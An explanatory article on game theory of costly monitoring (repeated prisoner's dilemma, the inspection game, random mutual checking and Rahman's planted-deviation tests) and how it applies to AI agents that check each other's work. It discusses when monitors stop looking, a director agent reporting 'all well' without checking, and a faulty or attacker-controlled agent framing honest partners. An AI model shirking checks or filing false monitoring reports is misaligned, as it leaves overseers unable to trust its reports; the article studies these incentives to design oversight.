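# Sustaining cooperation among AI agents when monitoring is costly: delegated monitors and reputation

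## Why costly observation threatens cooperation

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard explanation of how self-interested agents come to cooperate. An agent is anything that chooses actions according to how much it gains from them, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Agents that expect to meet again can punish cheating in later encounters, and this prospect discourages cheating. Economists often apply the explanation to cartels, where each firm profits from a high common price but would profit more by secretly offering a discount.

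The explanation works only if somebody notices the cheating. Noticing takes time, computation or money, and an agent's monitoring cost is what it gives up to observe what another agent did in one period. Much of the theory sets this cost to zero, but it is positive for firms that have to find out what their rivals really charge. It is also positive for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks and often hand parts of those tasks to one another. To check whether its partner did the work properly, an agent has to read the partner's logs or do the work again.

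### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Suppose two agents share a job, and each can either check its own half carefully or skip the check to save effort. Checking is cooperation, and skipping is defection, which raises an agent's own immediate payoff but lowers the other's. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
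| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The same holds for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

Repetition changes the sums. Let the two play every period with no known end, and let each weigh next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next period as much as 9 now. Suppose both follow the rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. A defector collects 5 in place of 3, a one-off gain of 2. From the next period on it earns 1 in place of 3, a loss of 2 every time. Seen from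 today, those losses add up to

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2 × δ/(1−δ).

Permanent punishment therefore deters defection when

one-off gain ≤ δ/(1−δ) × per-period loss.

Here gain and loss are equal, so the condition holds once δ reaches 1/2. At δ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, and the defector loses 18 to gain 2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a version of the dilemma with the same threshold. Its only equilibrium is defection in every period until δ reaches 1/2, when many others appear at once, including permanent cooperation. They also note that cooperation cannot be sustained this way if the last period is fixed and known. Both agents defect in that period because no punishment can follow. Defection in the period before therefore can't be punished either, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies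 to every earlier period.

### The folk theorem and what it takes for granted

The grim trigger is one instance of a much more general result, the folk theorem. Sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it would get if the others did their worst and it responded as well as it could. In the table above, that minimum payoff is 1, since an agent facing a defector can always defect too. Earning 3 each meets this condition, but so do various lopsided arrangements, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

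The simplest version of the folk theorem, proved by the economist James Friedman, uses the grim trigger: after any deviation, everyone plays the one-shot equilibrium forever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham outline the proof in their course slides, *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. Agents need no extra incentive to carry out this punishment, because defecting is already the best reply to a defector. Fudenberg and Maskin wanted harsher punishments, in which the other players hold the deviator to the lowest payoff they can force on it for a limited time. These punishments can also hurt the punishers, who therefore need an incentive to carry them out. Any agent that fails to punish must be punished itself, as must any agent that fails to punish it, and so on. With three or more players, this requires an extra condition on the payoffs because, as Manea (2016) explains in the lecture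 notes *Repeated Games*, if a punisher and a deviator have identical payoffs, no scheme can reward one without rewarding the other.

All of this assumes that agents learn what the others did at no cost. The right-hand side of the deterrence condition comes entirely from the partner's switch to punishment. If the partner never finds out about a defection, that side is zero and any gain is enough to tempt an agent to defect. If the partner finds out only sometimes, the expected loss from a single defection shrinks in proportion.

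*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) describes how theorists have relaxed the assumption of perfect monitoring in stages. Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees exactly what the others did. Under noisy public monitoring, all agents see the same inaccurate signal, as when every firm in a market sees the price but not the quantities behind it. Under private monitoring, each agent has only its own signal. For instance, a firm may know only its own sales and have to guess whether a bad month came from a rival's discount or from weak demand.

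The difference between public and private signals matters most when punishment has to begin. Agents that see a public signal all start punishing at the same moment, even if the signal was wrong. But an agent that starts punishing because of a private signal looks like a defector to the others, who didn't see it. Theorists found the folk theorem much harder to extend to private signals.

In all these settings the quality of the information is fixed in advance, but Miyagawa and colleagues let agents choose it. In their model, each agent decides every period whether to pay for an exact view of what particular others did, and nobody else can tell whether it paid. Grim trigger then fails. Both agents are sure to cooperate in the first period under that rule, and an agent learns nothing by observing a partner whose action is already certain. So nobody pays to look, and a defection in the first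 period goes unseen.

Making behaviour random does not fix this by itself, because observing a partner is worthwhile only when what an agent sees would change what it does next. If each agent sometimes defects, but defecting is always among its best options whatever its partner did last time, it still has no use for the information.

Miyagawa and colleagues nevertheless prove a folk theorem for any level of observation cost. Their agents monitor one another only periodically, so the average cost per period stays small even if each observation is costly. The cost does affect how patient the agents must be, meaning how close to 1 their discount factor has to be. The strategies also require carefully randomised play and a public source of chance, such as a lottery. Ideal players can therefore still cooperate when observation is costly, but they need these demanding strategies in place of the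 simple ones that a person or a program might plausibly follow.

### The inspection game

The inspection game strips the difficulty down to two players and one period. Its early literature, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, survey, grew out of Cold War arms control, where one state might break a treaty in secret and the other had only so many inspections to spend. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, use a version with citizens and inspectors. Put in terms of a worker and an inspector, the payoffs are these, with the worker's first:

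| | Inspector looks | Inspector does not look |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker violates** | gain − penalty, reward − cost | gain, 0 |
| **Worker complies** | 0, −cost | 0, 0 |

The penalty for being caught exceeds the worker's gain from a violation, and the inspector's reward for catching a violation exceeds the cost of inspecting. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the worker always complies, the inspector has no reason to inspect and stops. If the inspector never inspects, the worker does better by violating. Once the worker violates, the inspector does better by inspecting, which makes compliance the worker's better choice again.

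In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. An agent is willing to randomise only between options with the same expected payoff, so each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its options. Let x be the probability that the worker violates and y the probability that the inspector inspects.

- Looking earns the inspector x × reward − cost on average, and not looking earns 0. The two are equal when **x = cost / reward**.
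- Violating earns the worker gain − y × penalty on average, and complying earns 0. The two are equal when **y = gain / penalty**.

Suppose a worker saves 4 by skipping a required step and loses 10 if caught, while an inspector loses 1 on each check and gains 5 for each violation caught. In equilibrium, the worker skips the step 20% of the time and the inspector checks 40% of the time. The inspector therefore finds nothing in 80% of checks, and 12% of all jobs contain a violation that nobody sees.

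Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the inspection rate to 20% but leaves the violation rate unchanged. Halving the cost of inspection instead lowers violations to 10% and leaves inspections at 40%. At the old inspection rate, the heavier penalty makes violating not worthwhile, so violations drop. With fewer violations to find, inspecting no longer covers its cost, so the inspector inspects less, and violations become worthwhile again. The violation rate settles only where the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, which depends only on the inspector's own cost and reward. By the same reasoning, the inspection rate depends only on what the worker stands to gain and lose.

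Ishikawa and Fontanari call the failure of penalties the central paradox of law enforcement. It is less general than it sounds, because it depends on the penalty never reaching the inspector. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues the inspector keeps the fine and also suffers the damage from violations that slip through. The violation rate there is

cost / (λ × (violator's profit + fine)),

where λ is the chance that an inspection actually catches the violator. A bigger fine does reduce violations in this version, since it gives the inspector more reason to look. The formula also puts a price on careless inspection. If λ halves, violations double, and so does the rate of inspection, as long as violating under inspection remains a losing bet. Both models suppose, too, that the players arrive at the right odds. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's large populations, where agents copy more successful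 peers, the rates circle round the equilibrium and never settle on it.

Harsher punishment may mostly reduce inspection rather than defection. To reduce defection, the designer of a group of agents has to make inspection less resource-intensive or more accurate, or reward the inspector more for what it finds.

### Free-riding on those who watch

The inspection game assumes a reward for the inspector but doesn't specify its source. In a group of equals, there may be no one to provide it. Suppose ten agents work together, and catching a defector is worth 20 to the group but the agent that does it loses 5. The group gains 15 overall. But if the benefit is spread evenly, each agent receives 2, so the one that caught the defector ends up 3 worse off while the other nine are each 2 better off. Each agent would therefore prefer that another agent do the monitoring.

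Second-order free-riding means leaving the burden of monitoring or punishing to others while benefiting from the cooperation it produces. Price et al. (2002) describe how this applies to punishment in human evolution. Individuals who cooperate but never punish do better than those who punish, so punishment should die out and cooperation should then break down. Punishing the non-punishers doesn't solve the problem, because individuals can leave that punishment to others too.

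In theory, Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme deals with this by punishing any agent that fails to punish another. But someone must observe whether each punishment is carried out, and that observation is costly too. An agent can be punished for not observing only if others know that it didn't observe, and in the model of Miyagawa and colleagues they have no way to know this.

Human subjects behave rather better than the theory suggests. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, put 240 people into groups of four for twenty rounds. Each round, a player received 22 units and could put up to 20 into a common pot, where every unit returned 0.4 to each member. Players then saw figures for what the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. The figures were right only half the time unless the player had paid for better ones. Figures that were always right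 cost 0.4 units in one condition and 2 in the other, and figures that were right three times in four cost half as much.

Most subjects paid a modest price for accuracy, though fewer did so when the price was higher, and almost nobody paid for a partial improvement in accuracy. Those who paid usually went on to punish low contributors, while those who didn't pay rarely punished anyone. Groups did significantly better when they had the option to pay. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the free-rider argument, but the prices were low and the subjects were people, many of whom seem to care about catching cheats for its own sake. A program that maximises its own payoff lacks that motive unless someone builds it in.

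Who does the monitoring also affects who will pay for it. In *Peers or Police?*, another laboratory experiment, DeAngelo and Gee found that free-riders would not fund detection when the group as a whole imposed sanctions, since their money would have helped catch them. Free-riders were willing to pay to detect others when peers monitored each other. A group that wants a common monitor may therefore find that the members who most need monitoring are the least willing to contribute.

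### What looking costs when the agents are AI systems

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a supervisor agent splits up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines the results. Each sub-agent works within its own context window, the limited stretch of text a language model can take in at once. The supervisor cannot see what a sub-agent read there unless someone passes it on, and often cannot see the sub-agent's reasoning either. The supervisor could ask for more of this material, but would then have to process it.

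In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of that processing in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They planted faults in a simulated trading firm of twelve language-model agents and tested several ways of identifying the faulty component. The accuracy figures below are ranges across three underlying models.

| Who examines the record | Tokens per case | Correct attributions |
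|---|---|---|
| One outside model reads the log | 21,000–40,000 | 33–54% |
| Every agent reads it, reports and votes privately | 492,000–583,000 | 67–85% |
| The agents also share reports and question each other | 2.0–3.3 million | 17–35 points below private voting |

Having every agent look for the source of the error cost 14 to 23 times as much as using a single reader, but found it far more often. Letting the agents discuss it multiplied the cost again and made their answers worse, because they converged on a component that looked suspicious but was usually harmless. However, these errors were planted, and no agent was trying to hide anything. An agent that had defected on purpose would presumably give less helpful evidence.

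Reading agents' records also takes time, during which a defector can carry on. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five AI systems for analysing these records. Their average cost ranged from about $5 to $44 per analysis, and their average wait from 15 to 48 minutes. Monitoring can cost much less when the job is narrow. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), an inspector agent checked the work of another agent that was designing mathematical models of materials. The inspector raised token use by 58% to 79% with one language model and by 52% to 229% with another, but added at most about 25 cents to the cost of a run. Whether that is expensive depends on how much harm a missed violation would do and how many runs there are.

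A client that checks an outsourced computation by rerunning it, rather than by reading about it, loses the benefit of outsourcing, as *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) points out. Often the client could not rerun it anyway. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), an exact check by re-execution requires the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the full input and the random seed, and a customer of a closed commercial model never has all of these. Cryptographic proofs avoid that requirement but are slow to produce. The most efficient earlier system took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read its prompt.

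*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The provider commits to the intermediate results of a computation and then opens a few of them on demand. For the Llama 2 model, this adds 0.97% to the provider's time, and the client's check takes 0.12% of the provider's time. The guarantee is statistical, since the client checks only selected layers. All methods of this kind check only whether the promised model ran, so an agent can run that model and still skip the step it agreed to do.

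Companies that deploy agents face the same costs on a larger scale. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, list the storage and processing of logs, computing power for automated checks, and human reviewers to decide whether a flagged action was really wrong. They also describe how the AI company Anthropic reduced one of these costs. Anthropic screens its models' outputs with classifiers, programs that flag breaches of policy, which once added 23% to the computing bill. It cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky.

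If a saving of that size carried over to checks between agents, defection in the inspection game would fall proportionally, provided the inspector's reward stayed the same. Defection would not fall to zero, because an inspector that never finds any has no reason to keep checking, however little each check costs. Any arrangement for sustaining cooperation among agents therefore has to settle who pays for monitoring and what gives the monitor a reason to do it.

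## Partners who check each other at random

A group can settle both questions without appointing anyone. Each agent bears the cost of watching a partner, and keeps watching because it risks being caught if it doesn't. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, proved that mutual checking can sustain cooperation however high the cost of each observation, as long as the players are patient enough and can make public announcements. Because their proof gives the players explicit instructions, we can see that following them would be demanding.

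### The model and the theorem

The players face the same game every period. As in the later model of Miyagawa and colleagues, each player can pay to see exactly what particular others did, and the others can't tell whether it did. A player learns nothing about those it doesn't observe. At the end of each period, all players simultaneously make public announcements, which cost nothing and may be false. The players also share a public lottery, which lets them mix combinations of actions in any proportion.

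Ben-Porath and Kahneman prove that the folk theorem still holds in this setting, however high the cost of monitoring. Players always fall slightly short of full efficiency because they incur some monitoring costs. But as players become more patient, they need to monitor less often, and the average cost per period tends to zero.

The payoffs must satisfy a condition called full dimensionality, as they must for Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments. This means one player's payoff can be raised or lowered without another's moving in step. With three players, the attainable payoffs, plotted as points in space, must fill a solid and not just a flat sheet.

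### A partnership with secret shirking

Ben-Porath and Kahneman illustrate the scheme with two partners who split what they produce. Output is either 12 or 0. It is 12 with probability 5/6 if both work, 1/2 if one works and 1/6 if neither does. Working costs a partner 4 in effort and shirking costs 1, which gives these average payoffs:

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
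| **A shirks** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, low output could result from shirking or bad luck. Radner, Myerson and Maskin showed earlier that if the partners can see only the output, their payoffs can never add up to more than 1, although two honest workers would earn 2 between them.

Suppose each partner can also pay C to see what the other did in one period. The partners divide time into segments of K periods and go through each segment as follows.

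1. Each partner secretly picks one period at random, and pays to watch the other in that period only.
2. Each also secretly picks two periods at random in which to switch, meaning that it plays the opposite of the agreed action. In all other periods it does as agreed.
3. When the segment ends, both speak at once. Each names the period it watched and what it saw, as well as the two periods in which it switched.
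4. If the accounts agree, the next segment begins. If they conflict, both partners shirk for ever.

The switches give each partner a reason to monitor the other. Without them, a partner could skip monitoring, report that the other had worked, and always be right. With them, that guess is wrong with probability 2/K. A partner that shirks more often than its two switches allow has to lie about at least one period, and the other is watching in that period with probability 1/K. The partners must make their announcements simultaneously, because one that heard the other's list of switches first could write a matching report without having looked. A group with a single monitor can test that monitor in a similar way, by secretly ordering a defection.

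Each partner must also be willing to pick its periods at random, which requires that no period suit it better than another. Looking costs money, and switching raises or lowers a partner's payoff depending on the agreed action. The partners therefore use the announcements to adjust the payoffs they aim for in the next segment by exactly enough to cancel these gains and losses.

That compensation tempts partners to lie about when they looked. Because of discounting, an early expense counts for more than a late one, so a partner that claims to have looked early receives slightly more. If there were only one switch and a partner happened to see it, that partner would know that the other had behaved as agreed in every other period, and could safely claim to have looked in period 1. There are two switches because a second one at an unknown time makes that claim risky.

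How long must a segment be? If each partner is to earn 1 − λ on average, where λ is a small sacrifice of efficiency, the condition is

C/K + 12/K < λ.

The 12 allows for four switches, two by each partner, each of which can change a partner's payoff by at most 3. The condition keeps the compensation small enough for the partners to deliver. With C = 3 and λ = 0.1, K must exceed 150. A single look costs three times what a period of honest work earns, but watching costs each partner only about 0.02 per period on average.

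The partners can still see their output and ignore it, but this is safe only while output is an unreliable guide to effort. If partners occasionally got proof of each other's actions without checking, each would wait for that proof, report it and never check.

### Why a coin toss each period fails

It would be simpler for each partner to look at random, with a fixed probability every period. Here too a partner must be indifferent between looking and not looking, so each look must raise its future payoff by enough to offset the cost of looking. But a partner can happen to look many periods in a row, and the compensation then accumulates.

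A partner that earns 0.9 per period with δ = 0.99 has a future worth 90. In this game, it can earn at most 1.5 per period, or 150 in all, if the other partner is to get at least the 0 it can secure alone. If each look lowers its payoff by 3 and a higher future payoff has to make up for that, about twenty looks in a row exhaust the possible increase. After that, the partner has no reason to look, so the other has no reason to work. Such a run is very unlikely when looks are rare, but it is possible, and an equilibrium must hold after every sequence of events that its strategies can produce.

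Dividing time into fixed segments of K periods removes the problem. Each partner checks exactly once per segment, at a random time, so the compensation due cannot exceed an amount the partners know in advance.

### Punishing both parties to a mismatch

When two accounts conflict, one of the two players has lied or failed to look, and nobody else can tell which, so the group punishes both. This is easy in the partnership, because mutual shirking is the worst that either player can inflict on the other. In most games, though, different actions hurt different players most. A group that keeps punishing the same pair may eventually be unable to threaten both of them with anything worse.

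With three or more players, Ben-Porath and Kahneman get round this by changing who monitors whom. If player A and its monitor B contradict each other, the group reduces both their payoffs slightly and gives them new partners, so they cannot contradict each other again. If A then contradicts its new monitor C, the group holds A for a fixed number of periods to the lowest payoff the other players can force on it. Afterwards A receives a double reduction, C receives a single one, and B gets its original payoff back, although nobody ever finds out whether B was at fault the first time.

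Two players have no one to swap with, so whenever their accounts conflict, each has to keep the other's payoff low. This can reduce the punisher's own payoff, so the players must again receive compensation based on what they say they did, which gives them a reason to lie during the punishment. Suppose the punishment lasts 400 periods and each player checks the other in one of them, chosen at random. A lie about one period has a 1 in 400 chance of discovery, and discovery restarts the punishment, which means losing 400 periods of cooperation. The expected loss is one period's worth of cooperation, and a single lie may gain more than that. Ben-Porath and Kahneman have the players check √400 = 20 times instead, which raises the chance of discovery to 1 in 20 and the expected loss to 20 periods' worth. As the punishment gets longer, the expected loss grows with the square root of its length,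 while the gain from one lie stays the same.

### Doing without announcements

Firms that exchanged monthly reports on each other's prices would soon be in trouble with the competition authorities, so partners may need to check each other without communicating. *Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2003) shows that they can do this in many games if looking is cheap. It also shows that the grim trigger's failure extends to every equilibrium in which players don't randomise. Without randomising, they can only repeat equilibria of the one-period game, even if looking costs almost nothing. But if players could see whether their partners had looked, a slightly modified grim trigger would work, because they could punish failure to look in the same way as defection.

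Miyagawa and colleagues' folk theorem for any observation cost came the following year. Instead of announcements, they rely on free but unreliable signals, such as each firm's own sales. They assume little about these signals. No action may rule out any signal, and each player's action must affect the odds of what at least one other player sees in at least some circumstances. The players then communicate through their ordinary actions, in three sorts of period.

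In a *cooperation period*, each player usually cooperates but occasionally makes a small deviation on purpose. After everyone acts, a public lottery determines whether all players check each other or none do, and usually none do. If they do check, a second draw selects one player, and if that player deviated, a punishment may begin. The odds of punishment are set so that players gain nothing on average by deviating.

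If no punishment begins, the next period is an *examination period*. The lottery selects an examinee and one other player. The examinee has to report whether that player cooperated in the previous period, choosing one action for yes and another for no. If it didn't monitor that player, it has to guess. The test gives players a reason to monitor even though nobody can see whether they do.

Players who looked already know the right answer, so none of them has an incentive to watch whether the examinee gives it. A referee therefore uses its free signal to judge the answer. Only the referee has that signal, so a *report period* may follow, in which the referee plays one action to approve and another to disapprove while everyone watches. Approval slightly raises the examinee's later payoff, and disapproval lowers it. Later payoffs also cancel whatever the referee gains or loses by its choice of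 action, so it has no reason to misreport. The players have an incentive to watch the report because another examination may come next, with a question about what somebody did in the report period.

Cooperation periods with the same target payoffs usually last a long time, so even a small change in those payoffs adds up to a large reward or penalty.

*A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost* (Hino, 2018) needs neither announcements nor informative free signals, though it places some restrictions on the payoffs and assumes that the observation cost is small. Hino randomized observation instead of action. A player in good standing always cooperates but looks only some of the time, and if it hasn't looked, it defects from then on. Its partner cannot tell whether it looked, so cannot be sure what it will do next, and that uncertainty makes looking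 worthwhile.

### How patient the partners must be

"Sufficiently patient" hides a large number. In the partnership with λ = 0.1, the proof credits a cheat with the highest payoff, 2, in every period of a segment. Honest play could be aiming for as little as 0.8 in that segment, so the cheat gains at most 1.2 × K. Against this it runs a risk of at least 1/K of losing 0.9 in every later period. Leaving aside the discounting within a segment, honesty pays if

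1.2 × K ≤ (1/K) × 0.9/(1 − δ), or 1/(1 − δ) ≥ (4/3) × K².

At K = 150 the right-hand side is 30,000, so δ is about 0.99997. If δ is the chance that the partnership survives another period, the partners must expect it to last 30,000 periods. When observation is free, the grim trigger sustains honest work in the same game at δ = 1/2, an expected duration of two periods.

This estimate is too harsh, as Ben-Porath and Kahneman wanted only to show that some δ below 1 is enough. A partner that shirked all the time would almost certainly be caught. If we count a separate risk for each extra shirk, and double the segments to 300 periods to leave more room for compensation, the requirement falls to roughly δ = 0.999, or a thousand expected periods. Two software agents might expect that many dealings if they serve the same client all day, but not if they meet for a single job.

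Dividing time into shorter periods makes players more patient from one period to the next (δ approaches 1), but it also shrinks the stakes of each period, and the cost of checking a partner may not shrink with them. A tax audit, for example, takes a long time even if it covers one taxpayer and one year. Lehrer and Solan (2018), in *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*, studied two players for whom one check costs far more than a single period is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome.

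The argument starts from the highest payoff that a player can get in any equilibrium. If that player checked its partner in the first period, its later payoff would have to be even higher to make up for the expense, but no equilibrium gives a higher payoff. The player therefore doesn't check, and its partner, knowing this, takes the action with the highest immediate payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma is defection. The best equilibrium is therefore no better than mutual defection.

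This is a limit on random checking, but it does not directly contradict Ben-Porath and Kahneman. In Lehrer and Solan's model, players see at once when a partner has observed them, and they make no announcements. In the segment scheme, a partner does not know until the segment ends whether the single check on it has already happened.

### Mistakes, indifference and innocent parties

A single misreading can also end cooperation for good. In these models a look always reveals the truth, so accounts never conflict if everyone follows the instructions in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's scheme. Suppose instead that each look in the partnership has a 1% chance of a misreading that produces a conflict. With two looks in each 150-period segment, two honest partners would have a conflict after about 50 segments on average, or 7,500 periods, and then shirk for ever. One per cent is also optimistic for AI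 agents that read each other's logs. In the *POIROT* experiment, at best 85% of faults were attributed correctly. The partners could make the punishment milder, but then they would have to be more patient still, or look more often.

Random checking is also fragile because players pick their periods at random only if the compensation makes them exactly indifferent. An error in someone's estimate of C would upset that balance. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, argue that theorists have paid too little attention to the robustness of the equilibria behind folk theorems. Under their standard, any deviation that makes a difference must lower the deviator's payoff by at least some fixed amount. Equilibria that meet this standard can't involve randomising, because a player that randomises is indifferent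 between its options. But when checking is costly and unobserved, players that don't randomise will never check. McLean and colleagues' remedy, developed for players with free private signals, is therefore not available here.

Every player also has to count the periods of a segment and remember its own switches, what it saw and who currently monitors whom. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, model players as simple machines that incur a running cost for each internal state. They show that any positive cost per state eliminates some payoffs that are attainable when states are free. They don't consider observation costs, but a machine that follows the segment scheme needs at least K states just to count the periods of a segment.

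Announcements may not be free either. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov let human subjects report what their partners had done. When reporting was free, most subjects reported and cooperated successfully. A charge strongly discouraged reporting. In Ben-Porath and Kahneman's scheme, a missing report would itself count as a deviation, so a modest charge need not prevent cooperation, but the compensation would have to cover it too.

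The hardest feature to accept is probably the punishment of innocent parties. In theory, the threat keeps everyone honest and nobody has to carry it out, but only if every player cares about its own payoff. A faulty agent, or one that an attacker controls, can ruin an honest partner in the two-player scheme with one false announcement. In a larger group, it can contradict each new monitor it is given, and each monitor takes the penalty in turn. The scheme of Miyagawa and colleagues penalises innocent players even when nothing has gone wrong, because the referee randomises its verdict. An examinee that answers correctly still meets with disapproval at least one time in ten, though bonuses for approval make up for this on average. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's rules don't compensate an honest player that is punished, and the player can't prove its innocence because nobody else observed what happened.

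## A director who reports to the group and is secretly tested

Random mutual checking asks a lot of every member, so a group may prefer to hand the watching to a single agent, a director, whose reports decide whom the others punish. A director equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which the workers cooperate because a director watches them, and the director watches because it too would lose by failing to. Its rules are short:

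- In each period, the director looks at some workers, chosen at random, and tells the whole group what they did.
- The others stop dealing with any worker that the director reports for defecting, and go on dealing with the rest.
- The group pays the director a fee as long as its reports stand up. If one proves wrong, the group dismisses the director and appoints another agent.

For the arrangement to be stable, a worker must gain more from cooperating than from defecting and hoping to go unseen. The director must also gain more from looking and reporting the truth than from making up a report, which is much harder to arrange.

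### What delegation saves

Suppose there are ten workers. Each earns v = 1 per period while the others trust it and 0 once they exclude it. A worker that defects gains an extra g = 1 immediately. With δ = 0.95, earning 1 per period starting next period is worth δ/(1−δ) = 19 today. Checking one worker once costs m = 0.5.

If the director looks at each worker with probability p, a defector gains 1 and loses 19 with probability p. Cooperating pays when

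g ≤ p × δv/(1−δ), or p ≥ g(1−δ)/(δv) ≈ 0.053.

Each worker therefore needs about one look every 19 periods. Monitoring ten workers costs 10 × 0.053 × 0.5, or about 0.26 per period.

If there is no director and the workers keep what they see to themselves, each of a worker's nine colleagues can withdraw only the ninth of the worker's income that it supplies. By the same calculation, every colleague must then look with probability 0.053, and monitoring costs the group nine times as much, about 2.4 per period. Delegation removes this duplication, but somebody still has to look at each worker once in 19 periods. Workers who announced what they saw, like Ben-Porath and Kahneman's players, could manage with as few looks as a director. A director would still have the advantage that only one agent needs a reason to look.

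### Why "all well" is a safe report

If nobody defects, a director that never checks and always reports "all well" is always correct. It keeps its fee, saves 0.26 per period, and leaves no evidence that would distinguish it from a diligent director.

As in the inspection game, a director that deters defection no longer has a reason to check for it. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) attributes this to the inspector's inability to commit in advance to a level of checking.

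Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a way to give a monitor a reason to check. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title illustrates it with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself, and pays Bob only if his report agrees with what she did. Bob then has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

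The missing money is a planted deviation, a breach secretly ordered to test whether the monitor reports it. Rahman found such tests in wide use. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to its baggage inspectors' screens. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which assigns small tasks to people, occasionally includes images whose quality is already known to test the workers.

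Suppose the ten workers pay their director a fee of F = 0.5 per period, small enough per head to leave out of v. When the director is due to look at a worker, a trusted source secretly orders that worker to defect with probability q. Afterwards the source tells the group, which dismisses the director if its report didn't match the order. A director that skips a look and reports "all well" saves 0.5, but with probability q it loses its post, which brings in F − 0.26 in every later period. It therefore looks when

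m ≤ δq(F − 0.26)/(1−δ).

The post is worth 4.5 to the director, so q must be at least 0.11, ignoring losses from the planted deviations, which means about one look in nine must be a test. The director looks about once every two periods, so the group needs a planted deviation roughly every 17 periods. This assumes that the source also determines when the director looks. If the director chose when to look, the source would have to order defections in 11% of all jobs, which is more than one per period.

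This value of q is the cost of a look divided by what the director stands to lose. The violation rate in the inspection game was likewise the cost divided by the reward. So violations still happen with planting, but the group can choose which ones and protect itself from the damage. Planting also works only if the director has something to lose. With a fee of 0.3, seven looks in ten would have to be tests. With a fee of 0.26, the director only just covers its costs, so no amount of testing will make it look.

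### Rahman's contract

Rahman's basic model has a monitor called Robinson and a worker called Friday. Monitoring costs Robinson 1 and working costs Friday 1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors. Monitoring produces nothing, so the ideal would be for Friday to work while Robinson rests. But if Robinson always rests, Friday's pay can't depend on his effort, so Friday shirks. Nor can Friday be made to work all the time, because Robinson would then report "worked" without looking.

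A mediator can avoid this problem by giving secret instructions. With probability σ it tells Robinson to monitor, and independently, with probability μ, it tells Friday to work. Neither learns the other's instructions. If Robinson was told to rest, neither is paid. If he was told to monitor, the mediator pays them as follows after he reports.

| | Friday had orders to work | Friday had orders to shirk |
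|---|---|---|
| **Robinson reports "worked"** | Robinson 1/μ, Friday 1/σ | 0, 0 |
| **Robinson reports "shirked"** | 0, 0 | Robinson 1/(1−μ), Friday 0 |

Let μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1. Robinson then earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he monitors, he is always right and earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves 1 after subtracting his effort of 1. If he rests and always reports "worked", he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, and if he always reports "shirked", he earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. He therefore gains nothing by guessing instead of monitoring. When Friday has orders to work, he receives 10 with probability 0.1, which just covers his effort.

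With slightly larger payments, both men strictly prefer to obey. This is possible because the mediator does the randomising and each man only receives an instruction. The partners in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model did their own randomising, so they had to be exactly indifferent between their options.

As μ approaches 1 and σ approaches 0, Friday almost always works and Robinson almost always rests. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement, because the contract can bring behaviour arbitrarily close to the ideal but never reach it. Rarer tests require larger payments. If only one look in 100 is a test, Robinson must receive 100 for spotting it. If no payment may exceed nine times the cost of a look, at least one look in nine must be a test. This limit applies to the group of ten, since its director's post is worth 4.5 and a look costs 0.5. Payments in a repeated game take the form of future income,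 so the agents' patience determines how large they can be.

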